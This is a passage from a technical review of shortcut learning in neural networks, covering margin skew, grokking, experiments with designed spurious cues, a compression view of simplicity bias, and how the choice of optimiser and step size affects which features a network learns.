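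Nagarajan and colleagues also isolated statistical skew in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, added a cue that agreed with the label to one copy and a cue that conflicted with it to the other, and then repeated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as common. Repeating examples does not change the max-margin solution, but a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the cue than when they were trained on equal numbers of each copy.

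### Geometric skew

The other reason, *geometric skew*, does not go away with more training, because the max-margin solution itself uses the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the max-margin weights for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images get longer as the number of training examples increases, presumably because larger samples include harder cases. A classifier that uses only the structured features therefore needs long weights to fit all the examples. Putting some weight on the cue allows shorter weights, because the cue handles the majority of examples and the structured features are needed mainly to fit the few exceptions.

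Let κ be the length of the structured weights needed for the conflicting examples alone, divided by the length needed for all examples. For a cue of strength 1, the informal version of the theorem bounds the weight on the cue between 1 − 2√κ and 1/κ − 1. If κ = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin of a majority example by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any such example whose margin was 1. If κ = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. As conflicting examples become rarer (smaller q), κ shrinks and the permanent reliance on the cue grows.

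### Memorising the exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear task in which noise makes memorisation possible. One coordinate gives the label exactly, another is a cue of strength 10 with q = 0.1, and the remaining 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with the logistic loss for 50,000 passes. It classified all training examples correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time where the cue was right and about 30% of the time where the cue was wrong. On balanced data, its distance would be about 0.2 from the shortcut and 0.4 from the rule.

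The model had fitted the conflicting training examples through their noise. The max-margin solution can do the same, because combining the cue with the noise can require smaller weights than using the rule. A margin of 1 from the rule alone requires a weight vector with a squared length of 1. Using the cue for the same margin requires only 1/100, because the cue is ten times as strong, but the noise must then contribute 2 on each conflicting example to overcome the cue. With k such examples and d noise coordinates, this adds about 4k/d to the squared length, ignoring chance overlaps between the noise of different examples. For 10 conflicting examples and 300 noise coordinates, the total is about 0.14, far below 1.

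Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the rule if fewer than a tenth of the examples conflict, the cue is strong enough, and the number of noise coordinates exceeds a constant times k·log(3n), where n is the number of training examples. The result also covers models with fewer weights than examples if q is below a constant divided by log(3n).

Their experiment may not show this limit, however. By the same arithmetic, memorising stops saving length once k exceeds about 75, and the experiment had about 100 conflicting examples. Slow convergence is another possible explanation. A gradient step on those examples raises each one's margin about three times as much through its own noise as through the rule coordinate they share. The model can therefore memorise them before the rule overtakes the cue, and once they are memorised, little gradient is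 left.

Puli and colleagues proposed *margin control*, a family of losses that stop decreasing once the margin is large enough. They proved that a linear classifier with fewer coordinates than training examples, and the same positive margin on every example, uses only the rule. Spectral decoupling is one of these losses. Another adds λ·log(1 + f²) to the logistic loss, where f is the output. The σ-stitch loss follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and then rises. The σ-damp loss shrinks large margins before computing the logistic loss, so its minimum is at a finite margin. On the linear task, σ-damp gave nearly perfect test accuracy.

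They also tested these losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, where the cue is the mention of a demographic group. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 |
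| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, and every method, including plain cross-entropy, used weight decay and early stopping tuned on the worst group. On CelebA, the choice of learning rate and weight decay alone changed the cross-entropy result by more than 20 points. The table therefore shows that controlling margins helps under tuned training, but it doesn't show how unpenalised cross-entropy behaves. Margin control also doesn't always remove the preference for the cue, since Lim and colleagues found that the preference remained in their noisy clusters.

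Squared loss controls margins without an added penalty, because it pulls every margin towards 1. On Puli and colleagues' linear task, only the rule gives a margin of exactly 1 on all 1,000 examples, so training with squared loss alone would converge to the rule.

### Grokking without weight decay

In *grokking*, a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The usual task is modular arithmetic, such as predicting (a + b) mod 113 after training on some of the possible pairs. Before it groks, the network has memorised those pairs and does badly on the rest.

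A shortcut, as the term is used here, relies on a cue that also appears in new examples, where it can be right or wrong. Memorisation does not count as one because a memorised answer applies to a single training example, so it cannot be tested on balanced data and has no hitting time S. But a network that has learned a cue and memorised the exceptions has almost no training loss left to reduce, like a network that has memorised its training data but not yet grokked. Grokking experiments therefore help show whether training can still reach the rule from that point.

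With cross-entropy, it often cannot. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, removed weight decay from a one-layer transformer and found no grokking, nor any sign that the generalising algorithm was forming. Several studies from 2026 agree:

- In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five networks trained with Adam on addition mod 31 grokked within 15,000 passes, whereas every network that had weight decay and fitted the training set did.
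- In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together with AdamW never grokked at zero weight decay. At 0.1 they took about 98,000 steps, and at 1.0 about 13,000.
- *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) concludes that weight decay is the main control on both whether and when grokking occurs.

These failures are established only for the training budgets used. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a grokking delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and a weak weight decay, so under that mechanism the delay grows without bound as the weight decay goes to zero.

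Networks can grok without weight decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), two of ten small networks did so on addition mod 10 when trained on 80% of the pairs. Nine grokked at a weight decay of 0.1, and none did at 1.0. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a fully connected network that grokked without weight decay but later lost its ability to generalise while its weights kept growing. With a weight decay of 0.01, its test accuracy stayed near its peak.

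Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors are part of the reason networks fail to generalise without weight decay. They trained networks with two hidden layers using cross-entropy and the full training set at every step. After fitting the data, the networks reduced the loss mostly by scaling up all their outputs, which does not change any prediction. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the output for the correct class exceeds the others by about 16, rounding makes the computed loss exactly zero and removes the correct-class part of the gradient. On medium-sized training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when rounding errors set in, and 64-bit arithmetic let it rise further. With only 40% of the pairs for training, 64-bit arithmetic did not help.

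Two changes did produce generalisation in that harder setting, both without weight decay. The first replaced the exponential in the softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, with a function called StableMax that grows only linearly. Networks then grokked even though their weights grew substantially. Besides fixing the rounding, StableMax gives a loss that, for two classes with opposite outputs, falls as one over the square of the margin, so well-classified examples keep much larger gradients than under cross-entropy. The second change removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. With it, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

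A network cannot keep lowering squared loss indefinitely by scaling up its outputs. Prieto and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found grokking in shallow networks trained with squared loss and no regularisation, but they found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved when this happens in a small model. Each input contains the label multiplied by a small number ε, plus d noise coordinates. The model multiplies two trainable weights to use the label coordinate and has one weight for each noise coordinate. With squared loss and no weight decay, it quickly fits what it can through the noise. After that, the rule's contribution c grows approximately as

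dc/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n)c(1 − c),

where n is the number of examples and 1 − d/n is the average share of the labels' variation that noise cannot fit. This is the logistic equation from the section on small starting weights. With n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, the growth rate is 0.002, so the rule takes thousands of units of time to appear if c starts at 0.01. If d exceeds n, the noise fits every label, the rule stops growing and test accuracy stays at 50%.

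Weight decay can even prevent learning, as in the same example, where a strength of 0.001 stops the rule from growing. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) describes the opposite effect in another linear model. There, the test loss levels off because some directions have eigenvalue zero, and weight decay lets it fall further.

### Which losses and conflict shares allow an exit

If q is zero, neither squared loss nor cross-entropy makes the linear two-coordinate model leave a dominant cue. Non-linear networks might leave the cue through some other implicit bias, but none of these results shows that they will.

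If q is above zero and the network cannot memorise the exceptions, the two-coordinate model learns the rule in a practical number of steps with either squared or logistic loss. Lowering q from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the crossing time from hundreds of steps to thousands with squared loss, and from thousands to tens of thousands with logistic loss. The estimated crossing times for XOR are also practical.

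When the network can memorise, whether training leaves the shortcut no longer depends only on q, the fraction of examples that conflict with it. In Puli and colleagues' task, it depends on how the number of conflicting examples, qn, compares with the number of noise coordinates. If q is 0.01, a dataset of 1,000 examples contains 10 exceptions, which are easy to memorise with 300 noise coordinates, but a dataset of 100,000 contains 1,000 exceptions, which are not. In the linear models, training with squared loss still learns the rule if there are fewer coordinates than examples and the rule is free of noise. Training with cross-entropy may keep the shortcut permanently, or for longer than anyone would train. Large image networks can usually memorise their whole training set, so they may leave the shortcut when nothing penalises it, but these results don't guarantee that they will.

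## Experiments on data with designed shortcuts

The memorisation results above come mostly from linear models, so they don't show what non-linear networks do when a shortcut and a rule are both available. Researchers test this by building data that contain both, training a network normally, and then *scrambling* one feature in the test data. Scrambling replaces each example's value for that feature with the value from another, randomly chosen example, which breaks the link to the label but keeps the overall distribution of values. The network depended on the feature if accuracy falls to chance, and was not using it if the outputs stay the same. Scrambling the shortcut in a two-class task produces balanced data, because the shortcut is then right half the time.

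Qiu and colleagues' Boolean experiments tracked both solutions throughout training. The experiments below tested only finished networks to see which feature they used. They can therefore show that the shortcut dominates, but not that the network learned it first.

### Slabs and paired images

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data from two kinds of coordinate. In a *linear* coordinate, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. In a *k-slab* coordinate, the two classes alternate across k separate intervals, so separating them takes k − 1 thresholds. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces the decision boundary needs.

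Their main dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and each of the 50 determines the label on its own. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all classified it perfectly using only the linear coordinate. Scrambling all 49 slab coordinates at once left the networks' outputs almost unchanged, while scrambling the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. When the researchers removed the linear coordinate, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and again reached 100% accuracy.

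In another dataset, the simplest feature was a five-slab coordinate and the rest were seven-slab coordinates. Networks relied on the five-slab coordinate alone, although they had ignored features of that kind in the first dataset. Whether networks use a feature therefore depends on how simple it is compared with the others.

The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. All four classified new pairs perfectly but ignored the vehicles. To show this, they scored how well the outputs separated the classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the vehicles did not change the score, while scrambling the digits lowered it from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.53. The vehicles were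 learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% on them when it had no digits to use.

These runs used a very small weight decay and stopped once the training loss fell below 0.01. Both features were perfect (q = 0).

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights and no penalty. The data have one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. The three-slab coordinate is 0 for one class and +1 or −1 at random for the other, so its average product with the label is zero. It therefore gets almost no gradient at the start, like the bits of an exclusive-or. The theorem follows training until the margins are close to 1, where the hinge loss used in the proof reaches zero and learning stops. By then, each unit's weight on the linear coordinate is about √d times its weight on the three-slab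 coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. The constants in the proof require d to exceed 10³⁰⁰, so the evidence for networks of realistic size comes from the experiments.

### When the simple feature is wrong 5% of the time

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is more directly relevant to training without a penalty. They placed 10% of the examples at random inside the gap of the linear coordinate, where its sign is right only half the time, so q = 0.05, as in Waterbirds. The other 49 coordinates were seven-slabs, each always right.

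The researchers searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for six fully connected networks, allowing up to 10 million updates per run. The best setting for four of the six had no weight decay. Every network still relied on the linear coordinate. Accuracy was 98.4–99.9% on the training data and 94.0–94.9% on new data, but fell to about 50% when they scrambled the linear coordinate. Without that coordinate, the networks could learn the seven slabs perfectly from the same 40,000 examples.

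The networks had memorised most of the roughly 2,000 training examples that the linear coordinate got wrong. So q above zero is not enough to make an unpenalised network leave a shortcut, at least when the training set is fixed. But training stopped once the loss was below 0.01, so the experiment can't rule out a much later switch like those seen in grokking.

Several common remedies also made no difference, including other activation functions and optimisers, dropout, and stronger weight decay. Averaging the outputs of several networks did not help, because they all used the same feature and made the same mistakes. On a noisier version of the data, a single network and an average of ten both scored about 75%.

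Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, made networks more robust, but only through the simpler features. On a dataset with ten five-slabs and ten seven-slabs, a classifier that used all of them could withstand changes of size 0.62, and one that used only the five-slabs could withstand 0.30. The adversarially trained networks withstood changes of up to 0.25 without using the seven-slabs. When Shah and colleagues trained networks against changes of 0.30 or more, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

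In one experiment, the researchers made a network learn the structured feature first by training it on seven-slabs alone. They then continued training on data that also had a linear coordinate. The network kept using the slabs but also came to rely on the linear coordinate. When they started instead from weights halfway between this network and a random one, the final network used only the linear coordinate.

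### Used, decodable and learned

Scrambling shows whether a feature affects a network's output. The network might still represent a feature that it does not use, which researchers can check with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the feature from the hidden layers. Even an untrained network passes on a good deal of information about its input, so to show that the network learned the feature in training, the probe has to do better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

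Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to MNIST-CIFAR with a method that gets networks to use the vehicles. The method first trains a four-layer network normally. It then finds the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix (its top singular vectors), restarts from new random weights, and keeps both the weights and their updates out of those directions. Each further round blocks three more directions per matrix. To see what each network used, Yunis swapped either the digits or the vehicles between the classes without changing the labels. A network that relies only on digits gets every example wrong when the digits are swapped. Over successive rounds, the networks began to use the vehicles, while their training error stayed close to zero.

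This shows that ordinary gradient steps can learn the vehicles once the easiest directions are blocked. It does not show that the first network had learned the vehicles without using them, because the later networks were trained from scratch under a constraint. The probes suggest that it had not, since Yunis found vehicle information substantially harder to read from the middle layers of early-round networks than from those of later rounds. Qiu and colleagues' Boolean networks are a clearer case of a feature that is learned but not used, because they still represented the cue after they had learned the rule.

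An earlier study by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen, *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020), examined which features networks represent in their hidden layers. In the summary by Hermann and colleagues, networks trained on images with two equally predictive features mostly represented only one, usually the one that a linear probe could read best before training. Because the probe measured availability before training, this result is independent evidence that availability matters. Shah and colleagues describe the study as showing that training can suppress features correlated with the one the network uses. In some cases, networks also relied on a less predictive feature with a linear relation to the label rather than a more predictive one with a non-linear relation.

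### Varying predictivity and availability separately

The slab experiments varied how predictive the simple feature was, but it was always the easiest one to extract. Hermann and colleagues built data in which they could set predictivity and ease of extraction independently. Each example has a core feature and a shortcut feature, both drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples on which its sign matches the label. It depends only on μ, which is 1.28 for 90% predictivity and 1.04 for 85%.

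Availability depends on how the features enter the input. The researchers multiply each feature by an amplification factor and by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then add the two features' vectors to form the input. A shortcut with 64 times the amplification of the core feature contributes 64 times as much to the input but carries no more information about the label. The researchers can also make a feature harder to extract, without changing its predictivity, by passing it through layers of a random non-linear network.

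They could not simply count any use of the shortcut as a fault. The two features were correlated within each class, and the best possible classifier uses both. They therefore compared each trained network with that classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of feature values. With predictions p coded as +1 and −1,

reliance = |average of p·sign(shortcut)| − |average of p·sign(core)|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

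Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally.

In several of the experiments, the core feature is 90% predictive, the shortcut is 85% predictive, and their correlation within each class is 0.6. The best classifier then gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network influenced equally by both features would have a bias of 0.67. A positive bias below that level means the network relies on the shortcut more than the best classifier does, but the core feature still has more influence. When the two features are equally predictive, the best classifier's reliance is zero, so any positive bias means the shortcut has more influence than the core feature.

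The standard network had eight layers and trained on 3,200 examples with squared loss and plain SGD. The listed settings include no weight decay. When two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they could prefer it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the other feature, the networks' bias toward it increased with depth. This bias was also larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear networks.

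The result for linear networks partly follows from how bias is measured. With two equally common classes, the best classifier in this setting is also the linear classifier that minimises squared loss, so a linear network trained to convergence on enough data must have a bias close to zero. It may still have followed the shortcut earlier in training, as the two-coordinate linear model did.

In Hermann and colleagues' kernel analysis of wide ReLU networks, mentioned earlier, the network favours the more available feature if that feature's amplification times its μ is larger than the other feature's. An 85% predictive shortcut would need only about 1.24 times the amplification of a 90% predictive core feature to be favoured. This condition gives the direction of the preference but not its size. The features first differ in a ninth derivative, so the difference could be extremely small when their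 amplifications are close to this threshold.

The same preference appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and encoded one feature in the colour of each. A ResNet-18 increasingly preferred the circle as the circle grew larger than the square. When the circle had four times the area, the network relied on it too much even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, networks trained from scratch more accurately classified images in which the bird and background conflicted when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or turned the background grey. Some of these Waterbirds runs used a weight decay of 0.00001. All the designs made the shortcut at least as available as the core feature, so they could not show how often networks favour a more available rule.

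### How much data the rule is worth

Availability and predictivity trade off against each other, but Hermann and colleagues' measure gives no common unit for them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express both in bits. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a predictor p, then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. For N examples, the total length of this *two-part code* is

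L(p) + N × (average of −log₂ p(y|x)),

where L(p) is the length of the predictor's description and p(y|x) is the probability that it gives to the true label. A simple cue has a small L(p) but costs more per example because it makes mistakes. A rule costs more at first, but this cost does not grow with N. Marty and colleagues' hypothesis is that a network trained on N examples uses whichever feature gives the shorter total.

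Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) from how quickly a network learns the feature on its own. They train the network on data in which only that feature is informative, measure the loss on examples it has not yet seen, and repeat with more and more data. The estimate is the total amount by which these losses exceed their final level, so a feature that takes few examples to learn counts as simple.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network learning from colour alone loses an extra 0.2 bits on each of the first 50 examples, so learning colour takes 10 bits. A network learning from digits loses 1 bit on each of the first 500 examples, 0.1 bits on each of the next 9,500, and nothing afterwards. Learning the finished digit predictor takes 500 + 950 = 1,450 bits. Learning a rough one, taken after 500 examples, takes 500 × 0.9 = 450 bits, but it still loses 0.1 bits per example.

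If colour gives the wrong label on a share q of examples, encoding the labels from colour takes H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per example. The code switches from colour to digits at the following dataset sizes.

| q | Colour's cost per example | Rough digit predictor is shorter above | Finished digit predictor is shorter above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.811 bits | 620 examples | 1,800 examples |
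| 0.05 | 0.286 bits | 2,400 examples | 5,000 examples |
| 0.005 | 0.045 bits | never | 32,000 examples |
| 0 | 0 bits | never | never |

At q = 0, the rule saves no bits, so no amount of data makes up for the bits needed to describe it. Memorising exceptions does not change the calculation much for other values of q, because listing which examples are exceptions also takes about H(q) bits per example.

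Marty and colleagues tested the hypothesis on coloured digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. In one scenario, the digit always gave the right label and colour gave it 75% of the time (q = 0.25). Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the digit. When q was larger, networks switched to the digit with fewer examples. Across many settings of this kind, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976. The observed changes were more gradual than predicted. Networks near the switch used both features, whereas each predictor in the code uses only one.

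In a second scenario, the digit was a simpler feature than the cue, which combined colour with a pattern in the last column of pixels. The digit predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. Colour was useless on its own because its meaning differed between two equally common groups of images. The pattern showed which group an image belonged to, but the network had to learn 50 patterns for each group. Networks trained on moderate amounts of data relied on the digit, the structured feature. More data made them less robust, because they switched to using colour and pattern together, which gave the label exactly in training but would fail if the patterns changed.

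This order appears across dataset sizes, not over training steps. Each network trained with a weight decay of 0.0001 until its performance stopped improving, so the results do not show whether a single run without weight decay would follow the same order.

The noisy slab data from Shah and colleagues help show what this description length measures. With q = 0.05 and 40,000 examples, correcting the linear coordinate's mistakes takes about 11,500 bits. A seven-slab rule written as an explicit formula needs only five more thresholds than a linear one, or perhaps 50 bits at ten bits each. A code based on the shortest formula would therefore have switched to the slab long before 40,000 examples, but the networks did not. The estimate that Marty and colleagues use could still fit this result, because it depends on how many examples a network needs to learn the slab, which may add far more than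 50 bits. The success of their estimate is therefore evidence that networks tend to use features they can learn from few examples, and weaker evidence that they tend to learn short programs.

### Parity features with noise

Paren separated predictivity and availability using parities, whose difficulty is better understood than that of digits or photographs. Each feature has its own block of d bits, and its value is the parity of about half of them. Lengthening the block makes a feature less available, and flipping one of its relevant bits in some examples makes it less predictive. Paren compared a three-layer fully connected network trained without weight decay to a small transformer trained with dropout and a weight decay of 0.001. Both used versions of the Adam optimiser.

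In one set of experiments, an eight-bit feature was right on 85% of examples (q = 0.15), while a second feature had between 6 and 12 bits and ranged in predictivity from chance to 100%. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network ended up using the more predictive feature in every setting, even when it was longer. The fully connected network therefore reached the structured solution without a regularisation penalty. When the perfect feature had only six bits, it was also the more available one and may have been learned first, but the final accuracies can't confirm this.

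Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a shortcut under similar conditions. This may be because their training set had only about 2,000 exceptions, while Paren's larger training sets have at least 12,000. More exceptions are harder to memorise, in line with the results for linear models. But the features, networks and optimisers also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of exceptions was the cause.

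Networks had more trouble when several weak cues competed with one perfect feature. Paren gave them five cues, each right 60% of the time, so a majority vote would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they failed to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the cues had only two bits each, the networks didn't fail until the perfect feature had 14 bits.

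The simplest cues did the least harm, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that simpler cues delayed the rule more. The experiment's design may explain the difference, because it changes the amount of distracting input along with the availability of the cues. Five two-bit cues contain 10 varying bits, while five six-bit cues contain 30, which gives a network many more irrelevant bits to fit and to use for memorising.

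When every batch contained fresh examples, the fully connected network used the perfect feature more successfully, but the transformer often did worse. Paren found the same contrast with a single parity and no shortcut. After 10,000 steps with a noiseless 18-bit feature, the transformer reached 76% test accuracy when trained on 8,000 examples. When trained on 80,000, it stayed at chance even on the training data. The larger dataset had only slowed learning, since the transformer reached 100% on both training and test data with ten times as many steps.

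More data therefore makes exceptions harder to memorise, which favours the rule, but it can also raise the number of steps a transformer needs to find the rule. In Paren's two-feature experiments with a fixed number of steps, the transformer did best with a dataset of intermediate size. Marty and colleagues avoided this problem by training each network until it stopped improving, so the switch they predicted may not appear in a run that ends earlier.

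## Experiments that change the optimiser, step size, batch size or starting weights

Paren's two networks differed in architecture, dropout and weight decay, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. A more direct test keeps the data and architecture fixed and changes one part of training, such as the optimiser or the batch size. Several groups have run such experiments, though most measured the network only after training, and some also tuned weight decay.

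### Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the recent size of its gradient. With its two averaging parameters set to zero, Adam becomes *sign descent*, in which every weight moves by the same amount η each step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A weight with a small but consistent gradient then moves as fast as one with a large gradient.

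Switching from gradient descent to sign descent can change the order of learning in the two-coordinate example. Under gradient descent from zero weights, the cue leads when B²(1 − 2q) > A². Under sign descent, both weights grow at the same rate, so the cue leads whenever B > A, for any q below one half. With A = 1, B = 2 and q = 0.05, the cue leads under both methods, but sign descent reduces its initial advantage from a ratio of 3.6 to a ratio of 2. With A = 1, B = 1.2 and q = 0.25, the rule leads under gradient descent and the cue leads under sign descent.

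Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, proved that the two methods can also produce different networks. In their example, one class is a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other is two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster. They analysed a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, trained on unlimited data with a loss linear in the margin.

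Under gradient flow, every hidden unit turns towards the horizontal axis, and the boundary becomes a vertical line. Under sign descent, the units that support the right-hand class end up pointing diagonally, because their vertical weights change as fast as their horizontal ones even though the vertical gradient is small. For units that support the left-hand class, the vertical steps alternate in sign and cancel out. The resulting boundary is bent and close to the best one. The practical gain in this example is small. With 5,000 training examples, Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent at a similar training loss.

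The differences were larger on data with shortcuts. In one test, each image contained a handwritten digit and a corner patch whose colour matched the digit's class. When Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours at test time, a two-layer network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of images correctly, and one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. A network that followed only the patch would have scored zero, so both mostly used the digit.

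In MNIST-CIFAR with q = 0.05, the digit is the cue and the vehicle is the rule. A ResNet-18's accuracy on the worst combination of digit and vehicle was 0.8% when trained with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so the shortcut still dominated on that combination with either optimiser. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%. Adam's hidden layers therefore made the vehicles easier to distinguish, even though the network made little use of them before retraining.

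They also used staircase functions from Qiu and colleagues, with a one-bit cue, a rule of degree 8 and q = 0.1. They compared the networks at similar training loss, again by retraining the last layer. For SGD, the correlation was 0.51 with the rule and 0.78 with the cue; for Adam, it was 0.87 with the rule and 0.36 with the cue. Because training loss was similar, faster progress by Adam is unlikely to explain the difference.

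Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the cue for contradiction. These networks started from pretrained weights, and the researchers tuned weight decay for each optimiser, so the results are weak evidence about unpenalised training. Adam does not always help, since the networks Shah and colleagues trained kept using the linear coordinate under every optimiser tested.

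*Some Optimizers are More Equal* (Kolahdouzi, Gunes and Etemad, 2025) also found that the choice of optimiser affects fairness between groups, particularly when the groups are very unequal in size.

### Muon and spectral descent

Muon is a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices. Before each step, it sets all the non-zero singular values of each matrix's gradient to roughly 1. *Spectral gradient descent*, a simplified version for use in proofs, sets them to exactly 1 and doesn't use momentum.

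Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe the effect on a two-layer linear network. As in the earlier analysis of small starting weights, each component of strength s is the product of two weights. Under spectral gradient flow from near zero, both weights grow at rate 1 until the component is complete, so the amount learned is

a(t) = min(t², s).

A component of strength s therefore takes time √s to learn, so the weakest components finish first. With strengths of 3 and 1, the network finishes learning the weak component at t = 1, when it has learned one third of the strong one. It finishes the strong one at t ≈ 1.73. Gradient flow from tiny weights would finish the strong component first.

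Spectral descent thus removes the head start of the strongest feature, which could be either the cue or the rule. To test the consequences, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with cross-entropy on handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose position always indicated the correct digit (q = 0). They then tested the network on digits without the pixel and on digits whose pixel indicated the wrong class.

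The network trained with SGD learned to use the digit first and began to rely on the pixel only later. Training therefore does not always reach the shortcut first, even when the shortcut is a single pixel, which is a very simple cue by most measures. The network trained with Muon began using the pixel earlier than the SGD network did. At the end of training, when the two features disagreed, the SGD network more often followed the digit, while the Muon network more often followed the pixel. The SGD network's preference remained stable in a run ten times as long.

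SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on digits alone when the pixel was dim, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough. Adam also did worse than SGD in the original setting. An optimiser's effect therefore depends on whether the cue or the rule is more available.

Linear probes could read both the digit and the pixel from the last hidden layer throughout training, so accuracy on conflicting images fell because the pixel gained influence on the output. The weights trained with Muon had a weight decay of 0.1, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the optimiser.

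A second experiment avoids this problem. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to continue cyclic sequences of the numbers 1 to 8 that advanced by a fixed amount at each step, using advances of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, the transformer also learned to continue sequences that advanced by −2. With Muon and no weight decay, it failed on these sequences, and adding weight decay did not help.

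The network here failed to generalise on a task with no designed cue, but the result suggests that learning everything at once can prevent a network from finding the structured solution. However, the advantage of SGD disappeared when the researchers added layer normalisation or extra feedforward layers, switched to cross-entropy, or reduced the size of the attention heads.

They found the same contrast in a linear network trained to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings, and both optimisers fitted those perfectly. SGD learned one shared representation that also worked for the other pairings, whereas spectral descent memorised the training pairings.

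*Sharpness-aware minimisation* also changes the relative speed at which a network learns features. It calculates each gradient after moving the weights a small distance ρ uphill. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, found that it made the learning times of different features more equal in linear self-attention. Their approximate equation for the weight v that learns a feature of strength λ is

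τ dv/dt = λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v,

where τ is a time constant. The right-hand side is negative when v is below 2ρ/√3, so the feature never starts to grow if the weight begins below that value. The result therefore needs a perturbation even smaller than the small starting weights.

### The implicit penalty from finite steps

The step size and batch size can favour one solution over another even when the optimiser stays the same. Over a time η, gradient flow on a loss L moves the weights from w to approximately

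w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The last term arises because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient descent step leaves this term out and ends at w − η∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², gradient flow would reach the same point, up to terms of order η³, if it followed the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Finite steps therefore act like a penalty on large gradients, although nobody has added one.

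In minibatch training, suppose that each pass through the data uses m batches once each, in random order, and that L_k is the loss on batch k. Expanding the m steps gives terms in which the step on one batch changes the gradient of a later one. No batch comes after itself, so these terms are missing the part that would pair each batch with itself. Averaged over the possible orders, the pass follows the modified loss

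L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖².

This equals the full-batch version plus η/4 times the variance of the batch gradients. The variance is roughly proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size, so the extra penalty is roughly proportional to η/b.

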